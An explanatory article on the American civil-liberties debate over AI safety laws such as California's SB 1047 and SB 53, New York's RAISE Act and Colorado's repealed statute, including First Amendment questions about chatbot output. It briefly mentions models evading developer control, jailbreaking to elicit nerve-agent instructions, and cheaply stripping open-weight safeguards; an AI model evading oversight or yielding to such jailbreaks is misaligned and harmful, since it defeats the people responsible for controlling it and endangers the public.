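# The civil-liberties case against AI safety regulation, and the replies to it

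## What are AI safety rules, and what is the civil-liberties objection to them?

AI safety rules are laws meant to prevent or limit harm from artificial intelligence systems. In the United States, most are state laws. California, New York and Illinois require the companies building the most powerful AI models to explain publicly how they guard against disasters. Other state laws cover chatbots that children use as companions, faked videos of politicians, and software used in deciding who gets a job or a loan.

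The civil-liberties objection holds that the loss of freedom under these laws outweighs the gain in safety. Technology companies, investors, free-speech groups and members of the Trump administration have all made it, though seldom in the same form. Some say the rules censor speech, others that they build one side's politics into AI systems or make the country poorer, and a few that the concern for safety serves a handful of rich people. The debate is mainly American because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, and because the First Amendment gives US judges unusually strong power to strike down laws that burden speech.

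### Two kinds of law under one name

A catastrophic-risk law targets mass casualties and other very large harms from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's SB 53 set the pattern. The statute, reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

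Harm on that scale counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that was already available in much the same form outside AI models. It does not cover an offensive joke or a slanted answer about immigration.

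An output law governs what an AI system says, shows or decides. New York has several, including one on AI companions, which are programs that simulate a lasting human relationship. According to Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety*, operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and must take reasonable measures to detect and address talk of suicide. A newer law, which the governor signed in October 2026, restricts emotionally manipulative or sycophantic replies to minors from June 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A rule against sycophancy regulates tone, which is much closer to what free-speech lawyers worry about than a rule on nerve agents.

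The two kinds of rules also apply to different groups. In 2025, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* distinguished bills against algorithmic discrimination (automated decisions that treat people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait), which apply to any organisation that uses AI tools, from New York's RAISE Act, which applies only to the developers of the most powerful models. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois statute to federal securities law. Companies must disclose information, and the public draws its own conclusions. Nothing in the statute's text lets the state say which models or outputs are good or bad.

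People on both sides confuse the two kinds of rules. *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, an April 2026 essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of a regime "to supervise what AI systems are allowed to say in advance". The two statutes it cites as examples are the algorithmic-discrimination laws of Colorado and Texas, which are both output laws. Yet it counts more than 1,200 AI bills from 2025 as part of the same pattern, while granting that many were narrow. Supporters of regulation make the same mistake when they answer a complaint about chatbot rules by pointing out how little SB 53 requires.

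### What the main statutes require

Five statutes come up often in this argument. In the table below, the New York entry is based on the final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois entry draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Illinois Senate Republicans' summary, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Colorado entry is based on Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The AB 2013 entry is based on the California legislature's digest of existing law, as reprinted in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

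| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties fall only on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same groups | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |
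| Illinois SB 315 | Chiefly large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and business users of AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, health care and the like | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; assess impacts; inform consumers and the attorney general | Never: the state repealed it in May 2026, before its start date of 30 June |
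| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Post documentation about the data used in training | 1 January 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it sets no safety standard. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, calls it "very light-touch" because it does not tell developers how to manage those risks. Legislators had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a plan for independent audits. The legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

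These laws are slightly stricter than "light-touch" suggests, though. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, which makes its voluntary promises legally binding. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the law and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow the framework counts as a breach. The state is preparing to use these powers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

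The 2025 version of the RAISE Act went further. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text drops that ban, but it forbids large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the nearest thing to a permit in any of the three catastrophic-risk laws. Developers must list names, addresses, major owners and contact people in the statement, but they don't have to disclose anything about what the model will say.

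Colorado legislators replaced the state's output law while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging it in court. The new statute, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. From January 2027, businesses must instead give notice when software materially influences an important decision about a person, explain an adverse result within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* adds that the statute exempts chat tools that answer questions or generate content, unless someone uses them to make such a decision.

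AB 2013 covers only what developers tell the public about training data. It applies regardless of how harmless a model is or what it outputs, so it belongs to neither kind. xAI has sued over that law too.

### The four claims

**The rules censor.** The fullest statement of this objection comes from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation. Its legislative counsel told Kentucky legislators that AI is a tool for speaking and finding things out, like the printing press or the internet (Coleman 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*). If so, AI safety rules can burden rights that courts have long recognised. A limit on what a general-purpose chatbot may say burdens the right to receive information, an identity check burdens the right to speak anonymously, and a mandatory label burdens the right not to speak the government's words. FIRE's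 *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) also warns that developers facing vague liability will suppress lawful answers to stay safe. Nobody can sue over an answer that a company trained its model never to give.

FIRE does not deny the harms, but says that the law of fraud, defamation and discrimination already covers them, whatever tool the wrongdoer used. It can also cite *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down California's law on election deepfakes. But that law regulated outputs, as do most of FIRE's other examples. Its case against catastrophic-risk laws therefore has to rest on compelled disclosure, which FIRE objects to when broad regulatory bills impose it on developers.

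**They favour a political side.** The meaning of "fairness" is contested, and a policy that one party says prevents discrimination may be discriminatory in the other's view. If a state can penalise a developer when a system's results differ between groups, the developer has to train the system on the state's idea of fairness. Because a few models answer questions for a great many people, even a slight bias affects many of them. xAI argued along these lines against Colorado. The Justice Department joined in, adding that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes forces companies to take race and sex into account, in breach of the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) quotes a statement in which Attorney General Pam Bondi said that Colorado was coercing companies into products that advance a "radical,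 far left worldview".

This is hard to apply to SB 53, because the bill has no rule about fairness or viewpoint and an earlier version passed the California Senate 37 to 0.

**They make the country poorer.** Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant" state ones. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Its supporters argue that every extra set of rules brings its own deadlines, forms and lawyers, which take money and time away from building things, and that China gains from any delay. The R Street Institute partly credits American free-speech and liability law for the country's lead in private AI investment, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States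 and $12.4 billion in China. The figures show an enormous lead, but not how much of it comes from the law rather than from other causes, such as deep capital markets.

People who hold this view usually want federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that displaces state laws. Pre-emption can also make rules stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking in November 2026 would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

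**They serve a few rich people.** This claim has two largely separate versions. The first is about regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. It holds that large companies ask for rules because they can afford auditors and compliance staff and start-ups can't. Marc Andreessen, a venture investor, and David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, have both argued this version. The second is that a few billionaires, many of them close to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), fund the research, the advocacy groups and the campaigns, and so make a private worry look like a public demand.

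The charge that SB 53 favors large technology companies has some support, since Anthropic, a frontier developer, backed the bill. But the committee's analysis also records that the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and that three more trade groups opposed it unless amended. These groups represent large technology companies, so their opposition is some evidence against the charge. Supporters of regulation, in turn, accuse powerful AI interests of trying to block it. In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a release from New York's governor, the RAISE Act's sponsor Alex Bores says that "AI oligarchs" tried to wipe out his bill.

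The people who make these four claims are at most allies of convenience. Anthropic and xAI, both AI companies, took opposite sides on state regulation. FIRE calls fighting discrimination a legitimate legislative goal and would leave it to existing civil-rights law, while the Justice Department attacked Colorado's anti-discrimination duty as itself discriminatory. R Street Institute agrees that many models reflect elite biases but tells conservatives not to build "a right-coded censorship machine". Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can accept the economic claim and reject the one about billionaires.

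### What the First Amendment does

The First Amendment forbids federal, state and local government to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. When a developer trains its chatbot to refuse a question, users may have good reason to complain, but the developer has not violated their constitutional rights. The developer may also have its own speech rights against the state. In support, Coleman cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that laws regulating the expressive choices of online platforms are subject to First Amendment review. The constitutional position is less clear when officials privately pressure a company to suppress something they could not lawfully ban, a practice lawyers call jawboning.

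Courts are most suspicious of content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its subject or message. A rule against all posters in a park is content-neutral, but a rule against only those about abortion is content-based. Courts would be even more suspicious of a rule against posters that take one particular side on abortion.

A prior restraint is an order or licensing requirement that restricts speech before it happens. Normally a newspaper can print what it likes and pays damages afterwards if a court finds a libel. Under a licensing requirement, the editor needs an official's approval before printing, and if the official refuses, readers can't judge whether the refusal was right. American courts presume prior restraints unconstitutional.

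Compelled speech is speech that the government forces someone to make. The classic case is *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), where the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his number plate. But the law also requires companies to disclose many things, such as the ingredients in a tin of soup, and courts generally allow this when the statement is factual and uncontroversial. Whether a safety framework that an AI company is required to publish is more like the motto or the list of ingredients is a serious legal question.

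When a law touches speech, a court picks one of three tests, known as levels of scrutiny.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test to pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A town law that allows "for sale" signs in front gardens but bans signs for election candidates would face this test and almost certainly fail, as most content-based laws do.

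Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing a message, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. A typical example is a ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after ten at night, which limits speech but treats a preacher and a rock band alike. Governments win many of these cases and lose some.

Under rational-basis review, a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. A bookshop must have fire exits, and an owner who challenged that requirement on free-speech grounds would lose.

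The choice of test often decides the case, so lawyers fight hardest over which one applies. A limit on the tone of a chatbot's replies to teenagers looks like a content-based rule, so challengers are likely to argue for strict scrutiny. A rule that only requires developers to secure model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, looks more like a fire-exit requirement. The central duty in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 is to write down and publish safety practices, which does not fit either comparison well.

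## How did the objection take shape?

The slogan behind the free-speech version of the objection, "code is speech", comes from a dispute about encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad, or posting it online where foreigners could download it, required an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him to apply for a licence, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that programmers explain ideas to one another in source code, so an official who can forbid its publication is a censor. Federal judges accepted that source code is speech, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000, before any court had finally settled the question.

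Critics of AI regulation borrowed the argument almost unchanged. They hold that model weights resemble code, that code is speech, and that a law restricting the release of weights is therefore censorship. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* lays out this argument but disagrees with it, mainly because weights, unlike source code, are not written by people or readable by them. Bernstein had also objected, more concretely, to having to ask an official before he published. In 2023 some people proposed the same requirement for AI.

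### Licences, Baptists and bootleggers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published a letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. In May, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed a one-sentence statement with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

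Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), answered in June with a 7,000-word essay. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explained the calls for regulation with an idea from economics called "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists campaigned for the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers made fortunes once the ban removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could wipe out humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank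 Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger.

Knowing who profits from a rule doesn't show whether the danger is real, and Andreessen partly admits this. He allows that the Baptists may be right, so he argues separately that AI is only mathematics and code, has no goals, and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also says that anyone paid by a university, think tank or campaign group to warn about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, his own firm, a16z, has a motive to play down the danger, since it invests in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm later reused the Baptists and bootleggers argument to explain why it had built its own political programme.

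Andreessen makes the civil-liberties argument later in the essay. He accepts that every platform must restrict some content, such as child pornography. But he thinks that once a system for restricting speech exists, officials and activists always demand more restrictions, and he cites social media as proof. He thinks the same people are involved in "AI alignment", which he takes to mean speech codes for machines. Researchers mostly use the term for making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. He ends the passage by telling readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

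This move let opponents treat worries about bioweapons and worries about hate speech as one project. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, objected that the people with the first worry don't appear to be the same people as those with the second. Jacobs had no personal reason to defend the pessimists, since he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

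In a second essay that October, which began "We are being lied to," Andreessen widened the complaint to pessimism about technology in general. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same month, and more people from the industry spoke up. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, an opinion piece, quotes Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain, calling licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Ng also accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said more gently that the pessimists might be helping big companies without meaning to.

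Some of the case was unsound. In November 2023 a16z sent Biden an open letter claiming that researchers had "resolved" the problem of nobody understanding how AI models work. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that one of the firm's partners later retracted the claim. Congress passed no licensing law, and the argument moved to California.

### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of a catastrophic-risk bill in September 2023 and introduced it as SB 1047 the following February. The bill changed so much over the next six months that many claims about it are true of only some drafts. The table compares three stages. The first column follows the 8 April draft in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The second is based on *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's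 official analysis of the bill with the committee's amendments. The third is based on the text the Legislature passed in August.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with over 10^26 operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; also covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
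| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or follow a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against them | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release | A yearly audit from 2026, with no certificate needed for release |
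| Emergency shutdown | Copies in the custody or control of "a person" | Any covered model, and any derivative the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight, along with other harms of similar gravity. Like SB 53, the bill excluded harm from information already available elsewhere. A developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage could owe up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a later violation.

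The bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such rule. Wiener and the committee both insisted that the bill's rule was not a licence, because the company judged the risk itself and needed no official's approval. That is true of the final text, but in June the committee proposed that from 2028 no covered model could go on sale without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, a requirement that was gone by August. The auditor would have been a private firm, but a developer who could not get a certificate could not have released the model, which is fairly close to needing the permission that Bernstein refused to ask for.

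### Who opposed it, and who answered

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, and start-ups and their investors joined them some months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. By then the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that a16z set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, and that Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

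Several prominent opponents of the bill were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom against it, and Nancy Pelosi issued her own press statement. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight*, on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that members of a gridlocked Congress were obstructing a state that was trying to act. The best-known academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. OpenAI also opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) notes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Its opposition fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, in which the leading laboratories are the "bootleggers" who support regulation because they stand to profit from it.

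Andreessen Horowitz (2024) gave the most detailed objections, in a letter to Wiener that August. The firm argued that federal law already makes it a crime to build a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack, so the state should punish bad conduct and leave the technology alone. It added that American software had flourished because the law normally applies when a product reaches customers, whereas SB 1047 would bind developers while they were still doing research. The letter opened with a constitutional argument based on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule by which courts strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily. It did not lead with the free-speech theory, though that theory already existed in 2024.

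Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who predicted in The Nation (2024) that the feared damage to AI progress would "fail to materialize". Wiener answered the investors in an open letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised the White House to do the safety testing he wanted to require. He also argued that the bill created little new liability, because anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims. But the court decision it quoted is about purely economic losses, while SB 1047 dealt with deaths and destroyed property.

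### Could founders have gone to jail?

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim grew out of a perjury clause in the bill. Under the April draft, a developer who concluded that a planned model would have no hazardous capability had to certify the grounds for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. Later drafts attached the same penalty to a yearly certificate of compliance.

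Y Combinator's claim was false. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something you know to be false. A mistaken forecast doesn't qualify. The April draft also treated a good-faith error as compliance, as long as the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

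a16z made a better argument from the same clause. It conceded that perjury requires wilfulness, but said that company officers would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody knows how to measure. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable disaster, and the certificates would end up telling the state very little. This is a sensible worry about incentives, and it holds even if no prosecutor ever brings a case. Legislators took the perjury clause out in August and left civil liability for false statements in its place.

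### Would open release have ended?

Li argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener replied that he had only ever meant models still in the developer's possession, but the drafts did not make this clear. The June definition limited shutdown to derivatives "controlled by the developer" but put no such limit on the covered model itself. Brookings accepts that this could have confused people, and the final text applied the limit to the covered model too.

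Liability was the more serious problem for open-weight models. A letter to Wiener on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats predicted that companies would stop releasing such models if they were liable for what other people did with them. The Assembly committee's analysis supports part of this. Under the June version of the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for an altered copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with a tiny amount of data. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and a statement by OpenAI that its models start to change after roughly 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range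 of fine-tuning.

The final bill kept that threshold but required only reasonable care. Developers still had to test what others could do by modifying a model, and to withhold the model if a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Brookings, a determined user could strip the safeguards from the open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a company releasing weights could not rely on having trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. If it had built a model that could really help someone cause mass casualties, it would probably have had to keep the weights private. Supporters wanted that result, but it is a real limit on open release, as the Lawfare essay acknowledges. The fear was groundless for the models that start-ups were then downloading because, according to Wiener, no publicly available model had used 10^26 operations.

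### Who else got the text wrong

Brookings identifies four misrepresentations by opponents, which concern perjury, the shutdown clause, the safety standard and the developers covered. On the safety standard, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and the co-signers of a coalition letter said that developers would have to guarantee, even before training, that nobody could misuse their models. The bill required reasonable assurance at that stage, which it explicitly said did not mean full certainty.

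Li warned that the bill would burden "budding coders", although it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. a16z answered that many start-ups raise more than that. This is true, but the threshold was for the cost of training a single model. The firm was also wrong to say that anybody who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and modifying a model made someone a developer only at an enormous scale. The firm was right that the summer drafts set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The final bill set one at $10 million.

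Supporters also gave simplified accounts of the bill. Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but according to the committee's analysis from two weeks earlier, the bill also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings describes the final bill as barring lawsuits until harm is imminent or has happened. In the text, that condition applies to fines for safety failures but not to court orders to stop a violation, which are listed as a separate remedy. Wiener also said that the bill covered any company doing business in California, but a16z correctly noted that no clause said so.

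Some amendments answered complaints about things the bill had never contained, but others fixed real faults that Brookings credits critics with finding. In the May version, for example, someone could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability for it. Anthropic asked for the change that weakened enforcement before any harm had occurred, which Brookings thinks removed much of the bill's protective power. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a looser standard but one that courts have applied for centuries.

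### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power instead of the risk they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

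Newsom's veto message doesn't mention prison, open-source software or free speech. He accepted that there was a problem to solve, agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if it was based on evidence. Taken at face value, his main objection is a reason to regulate more models, which few of the bill's opponents wanted. He may have had political reasons that he left out.

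When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent mass casualties, he contrasted it with more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month against "specific, known risks", including deepfakes. One of them was the election-deepfake law that a federal court later struck down in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Because that law regulated political speech, it was much easier to attack under the First Amendment than SB 1047.

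The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), Kohler and Klaus advised supporters of regulation to learn from the fight and tailor their next attempt.

### Why SB 53 passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

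SB 53 has no ban on releasing risky models, no shutdown requirement and no duty of care towards the victims of a disaster, so most of the earlier objections do not apply to it. It also goes some way towards meeting Newsom's demand for evidence. In an earlier analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, that acting early may prove useless and that waiting may leave society unprepared. Published safety plans and incident reports give legislators evidence to use before they have settled how dangerous the models are.

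Legislators softened the bill further before passing it. Late amendments listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, excused misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and barred cities and counties from adding their own frontier-model rules. Companies also no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, but had to send the state confidential summaries instead. Anthropic, which had asked for changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53.

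Others remained opposed. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that AI laboratories should be subject only to federal standards, and a16z again suggested that California's bills might breach the Commerce Clause. Both objections are about which government may regulate AI, so California legislators could not have resolved them by softening the bills.

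## Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

If a state fined a company because its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, the company would probably argue that the state was punishing speech. The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether that argument is correct. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it mostly avoid the question because they require developers to publish plans and do not regulate the model's answers. Laws that do regulate answers, such as those on companion chatbots, raise it directly.

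The usual case for protecting a chatbot's answers rests on the rights of people, and few in this debate claim that today's chatbots have rights of their own. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson made this case in a 2023 article. Volokh posted its introduction on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, under the title *Journal of Free Speech Law*. They think the First Amendment may protect a program's output because its creators have rights and, more importantly, because its users have rights to speak and to listen. FIRE takes much the same view. *AI + 1A* (2026), a longer defence by Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, relies mainly on the reader's right to receive information and the developer's right to edit.

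Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees with all of them. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), he argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. Salib also advises the Center for AI Safety, which issued the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and he says he wants to make room for safety laws.

### Why safety laws might have to govern outputs

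Programmers write the rules that an ordinary video game follows, but a language model follows its weights, which nobody writes and nobody can yet read well enough to predict what the model will do. Salib infers that a legislature cannot simply order developers to build safe weights and must instead let them train a model, then attach legal consequences to what the model produces. Those consequences could range from a fine for an occasional bad answer to a ban on releasing the model.

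Salib also thinks the law would have to cover answers that are not very dangerous. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts that get round the training, which is known as jailbreaking. If a model in testing explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, someone may later get it to explain how to make VX, a nerve agent. Salib therefore wants a "buffer zone" of regulated outputs around the deadly ones. First Amendment protection would make that zone hard to defend, because strict scrutiny requires a narrowly tailored law, and a law that penalises advice about rat poison in order to prevent nerve-gas attacks is not obviously narrow.

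The catastrophic-risk laws that legislators have since passed can avoid regulating outputs because they set no safety standard. SB 1047 did set one, and a developer could hardly have met it without testing what the model would say and do. So Salib is right that a law with a real safety standard tends to end up regulating outputs. He is less convincing when he calls every other approach second-best. A state can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, or make hospitals and power stations harder to hack, and neither measure regulates what a model says.

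### Does the developer speak through the model?

An editor who selects and arranges other people's articles is exercising his own right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a majority of the Supreme Court applied that idea to the way social media companies rank and remove posts. Barthold extends it to AI because a developer chooses the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the model should refuse, all of which affect the opinions the model produces. His best example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the message, and Google changed it. An essay in Lawfare similarly compares an AI company guiding its model through data and algorithms to a publisher guiding its newspaper by hiring reporters and setting procedures.

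Salib replies that an author needs to have something to say. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, had a message and made the scenes convey it. The makers of a chatbot instead want a machine that can say nearly anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably nobody at OpenAI has a view. Salib accepts that developers influence a model's values, but he compares this to bringing up a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind and the daughter says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody would attribute those words to the mother, who may dislike Aunt Jennifer.

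Each of them describes a different kind of answer. Google's historical pictures reflected a decision by people at Google, and the facts about rootworms did not. Salib's comparison with parents works for a model's general character but much less well for written policies on particular topics. A company that tells its model how to discuss abortion has taken a position, and a state that ordered it to change the policy would interfere with that position.

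The case law supports Barthold less than he wants. He admits that the passage in *Moody* about editing was not strictly necessary to the result. The Court also did not decide how to treat feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. His other main precedent is *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admitted nearly everyone and still had the right to exclude one group. But every group in a parade consists of people with a message of their own, and the dispute over chatbots is about whether anybody is in that position.

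The editorial theory has a further difficulty, which matters most for catastrophic risks. Developers have usually tried to prevent the worst answers. When a jailbroken model provides a recipe for a nerve agent, the answer contradicts the company's editorial judgment. A law that penalises such an answer may still be expensive for the company or unfair to it, but it is hard to see what company message the law suppresses.

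Salib thinks the company can't claim the answer as corporate speech either, because American law gives corporations speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by forming a company. If no person was speaking, the corporation has no person's speech rights to assert.

### Does the user speak?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that an AI system is its user's instrument, so a ban on what it writes is a ban on what the user writes. Salib tested this by asking GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. The poem described a sauce with cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. If a friend had written the poem at his request, the mistake would be the friend's. Salib thinks the same holds for a chatbot, because users ask it questions to get something they haven't already thought of.

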